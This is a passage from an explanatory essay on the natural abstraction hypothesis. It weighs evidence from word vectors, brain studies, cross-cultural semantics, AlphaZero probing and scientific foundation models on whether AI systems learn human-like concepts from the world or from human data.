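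The scores don't justify that conclusion. K-means minimises the squared distance from each item to the centre of its group, which is the second term of the formula. The human categories weren't chosen to minimise that distance, so they would probably score worse even if people and models had very similar concepts. People may well care about more than compression, but showing that would require a measure of spread based on human judgements.

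### Comparisons with the brain

Models and people can behave alike for different reasons, so some researchers compare models with brain activity directly. Du and colleagues found strong alignment between their 66 dimensions and activity in several brain regions, including ones that respond mainly to faces, bodies or places. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (Simkova, Doerig and colleagues, 2025) describes emerging evidence that vectors from language models predict brain responses to both pictures and language.

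A typical study fits a matrix that maps a model's vectors to the brain scans for some of the pictures, then tests its predictions on the others. The scores look low unless you know the noise ceiling. Scans are noisy, so the same person looking at the same picture twice produces two different readings. If the two readings have a correlation of 0.36 across many pictures, even a perfect model of the underlying response could correlate with either reading at only √0.36 = 0.6, which is the noise ceiling. A model that scores 0.3 has reached half of that ceiling and explains a quarter of the variance that any model could explain.

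A model may score high relative to the ceiling mainly because it separates faces, bodies and places, which would predict much of the activity in brain regions that respond to those categories. To show that a model shares finer human concepts, researchers would have to use it to predict differences within those categories, such as the different responses to two kitchens. The brain results make a match on broad categories more credible because they don't depend on how people choose to answer questions. They provide less evidence about the finer distinctions where models and people disagree.

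### Which humans?

Most of these experiments tested a narrow range of people. Grand and colleagues accepted only raters in the United States, and Peterson and colleagues also recruited people through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Muttenthaler and colleagues list differences between individuals and cultures as a limitation of their work. If concepts differ a lot between cultures, a match with American raters' concepts isn't a match with human concepts in general.

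Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, used word vectors from 41 languages to measure how closely word meanings align across languages. They compared each word's neighbours in one language with the neighbours of its translation in another. Meanings aligned best in highly structured domains such as numbers and kinship, and much less well for natural kinds, common actions and artefacts. They also aligned better between languages whose speakers lived near each other or had similar cultures.

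This is awkward for the hypothesis, since animals and plants are supposed to be its easy cases. One reply is that neighbouring words reflect what people say about a thing as well as what they count as an example of it. "Cow" might appear near words for worship in one language and words for beef in another because the cultures differ, even though both sets of speakers would pick out the same animals. This reply is plausible for cows but harder to apply to actions and artefacts, where the categories themselves may differ between languages.

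The other reply is that cultures choose from a common set of concepts, as McDougall suggested about Polynesian and Western navigators. The linguist William Croft, whom Shani and colleagues quote, held that the categories of different languages all map onto "a common conceptual space". But unless someone specifies the set in advance, any difference between cultures can be explained as a different choice from it.

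The claim that concepts are discrete makes the reply testable. If cultures choose from a limited list, the boundaries they draw should fall in a few places, with gaps between them. Smooth variation from one language to the next would mean that the list doesn't explain the boundaries. Word vectors from 41 languages can show that meanings differ, but not which of these patterns the differences follow.

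### How fine is the match?

The first part of the fifth step in the argument from king and queen is that a network's directions match human concepts. For ordinary categories such as birds and furniture, and for a few properties such as gender and danger, the evidence supports a real but imperfect match. The match is weaker for the broad groupings that connect categories and for the differences between members of one category. In vision models, applying a simple matrix closes much of the gap, which suggests that networks often differ from humans more in how much weight they give features than in which features they can represent.

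How much this matters depends on what the concept is used for. Someone who only needs a machine to pick out birds can tolerate one that doesn't represent penguins as unusual. Human values are a harder case because people mostly argue about borderline examples, where agreement on the category helps least.

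## Does the agreement come from the world or from human data?

Language models contain many human concepts, but people also wrote the text that the models learned from. The objection that shared data explains the match goes like this:

1. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote.
2. People write with human concepts, so those concepts affect which words occur together.
3. A network has to pick up these patterns to predict the text well, whether or not the concepts reflect anything outside human life.
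4. Language models would therefore contain human concepts even if the natural abstraction hypothesis were false.

If the objection is right, the hypothesis could still be true, but language models provide little evidence for it. Suppose you give the hypothesis a 50% chance, and you expect to find human concepts in a language model with 95% probability if it's true and 90% if it's false. Finding them then raises your 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or 51%. Finding them in a learner trained without any human descriptions would be stronger evidence. If the two probabilities were 80% and 30% for that learner, your 50% would rise to 73%.

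Two commenters on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) miss this. One offers king − man + woman as a reason to think that the hypothesis holds for current AI. The other calls the features that Anthropic and OpenAI extracted from their models "pretty conclusive evidence" for Wentworth's view, then adds that this is no surprise, because the models "were distilled from humans". But features that we would expect anyway from training on human data give the hypothesis less support.

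### First names and stereotypes

Word vectors capture pure conventions as easily as natural properties. The gender of first names, which is set only by custom, was among the properties that Grand and colleagues recovered best.

Stereotypes are a more troubling case. Nissim and colleagues traced some of the best-known examples to the scoring rule, but even they accept that word vectors contain social biases.

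Suppose that "she" occurs near "nurse" twice as often as chance predicts, and "he" half as often. The difference in PMI is log 2 − log ½ = log 4, or about 1.39, which pulls "nurse" towards the female end of the gender direction. The difference is the same whether most of the nurses in the text are women or writers assume that a nurse they know nothing about is a woman. PMI also doesn't distinguish a word that is female by definition, such as "queen", from one that isn't, such as "nurse". If writers' assumptions changed over a few decades, vectors trained on newer text should change too, even if the job itself stayed the same.

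Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that conventions are real regularities, as weather patterns are. Anyone who wants to predict what people will do has to learn their names, jobs and prejudices. Conventions often describe something less arbitrary, too. Other cultures have measured distance in cubits and yards instead of metres, but distance itself isn't a convention, and trees are taller than grass in any unit.

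That's a good reply to anyone who thinks conventions refute the hypothesis, but it doesn't help with the evidence. If a concept counts as natural whenever enough people use it, every human concept found in a language model will qualify, and finding one could never count against the hypothesis.

### Does a useful summary depend on the observer?

A more philosophical version of the objection is that whether a summary is useful depends on the observer's senses, goals, memory and scale.

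One critic uses a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white squares to illustrate how goals affect which concepts a program forms. Program A scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. Program B scores points for white squares around the edge and black squares in the middle. Both programs see the whole grid and have to be short. A will probably end up with the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and B with "edge" and "middle". A program with plenty of memory would need none of these concepts, since it could store a separate instruction for each of the 36 squares.

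The critic concludes that learners agree only if they have similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals. With those conditions, the hypothesis comes close to the trivial claim that identical learners have identical concepts.

One reply is that if both programs share a board, B keeps flipping squares that matter to A, so A has to predict B and also needs the concepts "edge" and "middle". Another reply is that a learner can do without natural abstractions, but this requires vastly more computation or data. The grid also lacks the conditions that are supposed to make abstractions natural, since no square is far from any other and no noise hides the details. It is a fair counterexample to the claim that all learners converge, but only weak evidence about physical systems such as gears and gases.

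The effect of differences in the senses is harder to judge. A deafblind person such as Helen Keller can learn most of the concepts other people have, which suggests that the concepts don't depend on one particular sense. But she learned many of them from people who could see and hear, so the shared-data objection applies to her too.

The argument from scale concerns a gas, the usual example of a natural abstraction. The entropy of a gas is S = k log W, where k is a constant and W is the number of microscopic arrangements that fit what the observer knows. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so there are infinitely many arrangements. To get a finite count, a physicist has to divide the possibilities into small cells and count those, but classical physics doesn't fix the size of a cell. Some critics infer that the quantities we call natural partly reflect our own choices.

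Cell size is a weak basis for that conclusion. If you cut every cell in half, W doubles for every state of the gas, so S rises by k log 2 for all of them and the entropy difference between any two states stays the same. The choice of which variables define a state matters more, and it raises the question of why we use energy and volume rather than some odd mixture of particle positions.

The usual answer is that collisions soon wipe out almost everything except a few quantities, regardless of who is observing. Wentworth's best guess is that the main reason is locality, meaning that things mostly affect what is near them in space and time. He expects that universes with very different physics would still produce many of the same high-level abstractions, including minds, as long as their physics was local.

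That is a good reason to prefer "the temperature in this room" to a variable that mixes distant places, but which variables are useful still depends on the observer's scale. For an imaginary creature that lived and died between two collisions, the particles' starting positions would be very useful and the temperature nearly useless. The gas example therefore supports the weaker claim that observers who work at the same scale will agree.

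Wentworth has also argued that, with enough data, a learner's starting assumptions should hardly matter. If one learner starts as though it had seen ten heads from a coin, and another as though it had seen ten tails, their initial estimates of the chance of heads are 100% and 0%. After 1,000 real flips with 600 heads, their estimates are 60.4% (610/1,010) and 59.4% (600/1,010).

This argument also supports the human-data explanation, because if data outweigh everything else, learners that study the same human text should agree for that reason alone. Adding photographs doesn't fully remove the human influence. A vision model can learn without labels telling it which things are trees, but people still decide what to photograph, and ordinary cameras record the light that human eyes can see.

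### Would an advanced AI have alien concepts?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, has written that AI systems think with concepts utterly unlike ours. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guesses that this belief accounts for most of their disagreement. He gives Yudkowsky a 10–20% chance of being right about it, and says a 99% chance of catastrophe would be a reasonable estimate if Yudkowsky is right.

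In his reply in the comments, Yudkowsky says an AI's concepts will probably overlap with ours when they are used only to predict nature, and he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in one. He expects less overlap for concepts about possible actions, and least for "reflective" concepts, which depend on the workings of the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand", because easiness isn't in the environment and an AI may have nothing that corresponds to human effort. He also counts human values and corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to accept correction) as reflective.

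About a year and a half later, Wentworth replied that of course an AI wouldn't apply "easy to understand" to itself as people do. It might still need the concept to predict people. The AI would then know what humans find easy, much as a zoologist knows what bats find easy, without using that knowledge to guide its own thinking.

The two of them largely agree about electrons. They disagree mainly about the concepts alignment researchers care about most, and Wentworth himself doubts that human values are natural abstractions.

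Another commenter expects powerful AIs to end up with concepts that resemble one another's but not ours, because he thinks making far better predictions than humans requires abandoning human concepts. If he is right, concepts would converge across AIs without being human-compatible. This position is harder to test, because neither agreement between networks nor human concepts in a model that learned to imitate human writing can rule it out. A better test is to examine the concepts of a system that outperforms people without having learned from them.

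### Chess without human games

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It plays better than any person when it combines its network with a search through possible moves. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) chose to study it in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* partly because earlier networks had been trained only on human data, which might be the only reason they had human-like concepts.

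They ran positions from 100,000 human games through the network and trained linear probes on its activations. Many of the concepts they looked for came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with hand-written rules for scoring a position. They added 116 of their own, such as forks, pins and pawn patterns. They fitted a probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 layers, repeating this at many points over a million training steps. As controls, they trained probes on the raw board and on random targets.

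By 64,000 steps, probes from the tenth layer onwards predicted Stockfish's overall score with an R² above 0.75, although their predictions were very poor early in training. Many concepts were easier to read from the activations than from the raw board, so the network had partly computed them. The probes also detected threats of checkmate, more accurately in later layers. A second training run produced much the same results.

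The finding about the overall score is the least surprising, because AlphaZero and Stockfish both estimate who is winning, and any two good estimates of the same thing will correlate. Narrower concepts such as mobility (how freely the pieces can move) are more informative, because nobody trained AlphaZero to track them. McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero's own evaluation of a position depended mainly on material (which pieces each side has) early in training, and that mobility and king safety became important predictors of it only later.

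AlphaZero's concepts seem to match human ones only partly. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's measure of material became harder to read from the later layers, which fits earlier observations that the two programs value material differently. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes show only correlation, so AlphaZero may not use the concepts in the form the probes detected. The test positions also came from human games, where human concepts may work unusually well.

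People invented the rules of chess and designed AlphaZero's network to receive the board as an eight-by-eight grid and examine it in small patches. But the rules don't mention mobility or king safety. AlphaZero and human players share an environment but not descriptions of it, which is the situation the hypothesis is about. The main limitation is that chess has no noise. One misplaced pawn can decide a game 20 moves later, whereas the position of one molecule in a gas soon stops mattering. The chess results therefore support convergence on human concepts but don't test Wentworth's explanation for it.

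Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for the opposite, concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't:

1. Search the activations for a direction that goes with a particular kind of plan, and keep the direction as simple as possible.
2. Discard it unless it contains information that appears in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.
3. Discard it unless another AI program that lacks the concept can learn it and use it.
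4. Turn the concepts that remain into chess puzzles.

In one puzzle, most players would capture with a rook on the king's side. AlphaZero instead moves its queen and begins to regroup on the other side. Four top grandmasters got better at finding AlphaZero's moves after studying examples like this.

These results fit the claim that a general learner can pick up an unfamiliar abstraction once it becomes relevant, as islanders could with snow. They also weaken the idea that better predictions always require concepts beyond human reach. But we can't infer from the grandmasters' success how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the third step removed anything that was hard to teach. The four grandmasters are also among the world's best players, so they don't represent people in general.

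### Models of matter

Atoms are closer than chess pieces to what the hypothesis is about. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models that process molecules, materials or proteins. Some take the three-dimensional positions of atoms and predict energies and forces. Others take a molecule as a string of letters, such as "CCO" for ethanol. The researchers gave different models the same structures and compared the resulting representations, mainly with a measure based on nearest neighbours.

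Huh and colleagues measured the agreement between vision models and language models. For small molecules, models that read strings and models that use atomic positions agreed more strongly than that. For proteins, the agreement between models of sequence and models of structure was nearly twice as strong as it was for small molecules. Among models that predict the energy of materials, the more accurate ones were more similar to the best one.

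Edamadaka and colleagues also estimated how many variables are needed to describe each model's representations. They found about 5 for a collection of small molecules and about 10 for a more varied collection of materials, with fairly similar values across models with very different designs. This is encouraging for abstractability, though the small molecules were all close to their most stable shapes and so didn't vary much to begin with.

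The results on training data are less encouraging, because for familiar materials, models with different designs but the same training data agreed more than models with the same design but different data. According to the paper's abstract, models trained on different datasets represent small molecules in highly similar ways, but the discussion reports that such models frequently learn non-overlapping information about them. Both statements may be accurate, since they rest on different measures, but the abstract alone gives too favorable an impression.

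The researchers then tested the models on large, complex molecules unlike the materials that most of the energy-predicting models had learned from. Nearly all of the models did badly, yet in some respects they agreed more. They had collapsed onto similar representations that left out important information, so their agreement was not a sign of accuracy. They also now grouped by design instead of by training data.

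Agreement between models is evidence about the world only if the models also predict the world well. But models that predict well don't always agree. The MACE-OFF family of models predicted the energies of small molecules accurately but had little in common with the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues suspect that MACE-OFF found a narrow solution, since one of the other models does much better on a broader set of molecules. That is plausible, but someone could explain away almost any exception in this way.

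Most of these models didn't learn from human descriptions, but people still shaped their data. Chemists chose which substances to include, and the energies came from simulations that approximate quantum mechanics. Models that learn from the same approximation will share its errors. The study also compares the models only with each other and doesn't check for human concepts such as "metal" or "acid", so it tests convergence but not human-compatibility.

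### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the descriptions while keeping the world the same. They could train three groups of networks on one forest:

- Recordings: sensors in random places, pointing in random directions, measure light, sound and heat well beyond the range of human senses. The networks learn to predict what distant sensors will record later.
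- Ordinary text: the networks learn from written accounts of the forest.
- Rewritten text: the accounts report the same facts, but with a strange vocabulary. "Blick" means a tree in the morning and a rock in the afternoon, while "drunt" means a rock in the morning and a tree in the afternoon.

The researchers would then give each network a few examples of a new word, all of them trees in the morning, and see what the network applied the word to in the afternoon. The two explanations lead to these predictions:

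| Training data | If concepts come from the world | If concepts come from human descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | Trees | No consistent preference for trees |
| Ordinary text | Trees | Trees |
| Rewritten text | Trees | Rocks |

Nearly all the evidence from language models belongs in the middle row, where both explanations make the same prediction. The test uses a new word because every network trained on rewritten text would have to learn "blick" anyway to predict its own data. A few examples are enough to learn the new word only if the network already favors one way of grouping things over the others. Wentworth made the same argument about how babies learn words.

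The result could easily be mixed. If the networks trained on recordings selected trees and those trained on rewritten text selected rocks, the world would be enough to produce the concept, but language could override it. That would fit the "useful" version of the hypothesis better than the "unique" one, and mean that an AI's concepts depend heavily on the text people train it on.

### Would the directions arise without human data?

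The fifth step in the argument from king and queen requires that the directions also arise without human-made data. AlphaZero is good evidence that some human concepts arise this way, at least in a small world with exact rules. The models of matter show that learners can partly converge without human descriptions, but also that they can agree because they share a dataset or a blind spot.

The fifth step remains a guess for the king and queen example that made the arithmetic famous, because none of this evidence is about gender or royalty. A network trained only on recordings of people would probably learn to tell men from women, since sex affects bodies and voices. It could learn about queens only from recordings of a society that has them, and even then it might not represent the difference between a king and a queen the way it represents the difference between a man and a woman.
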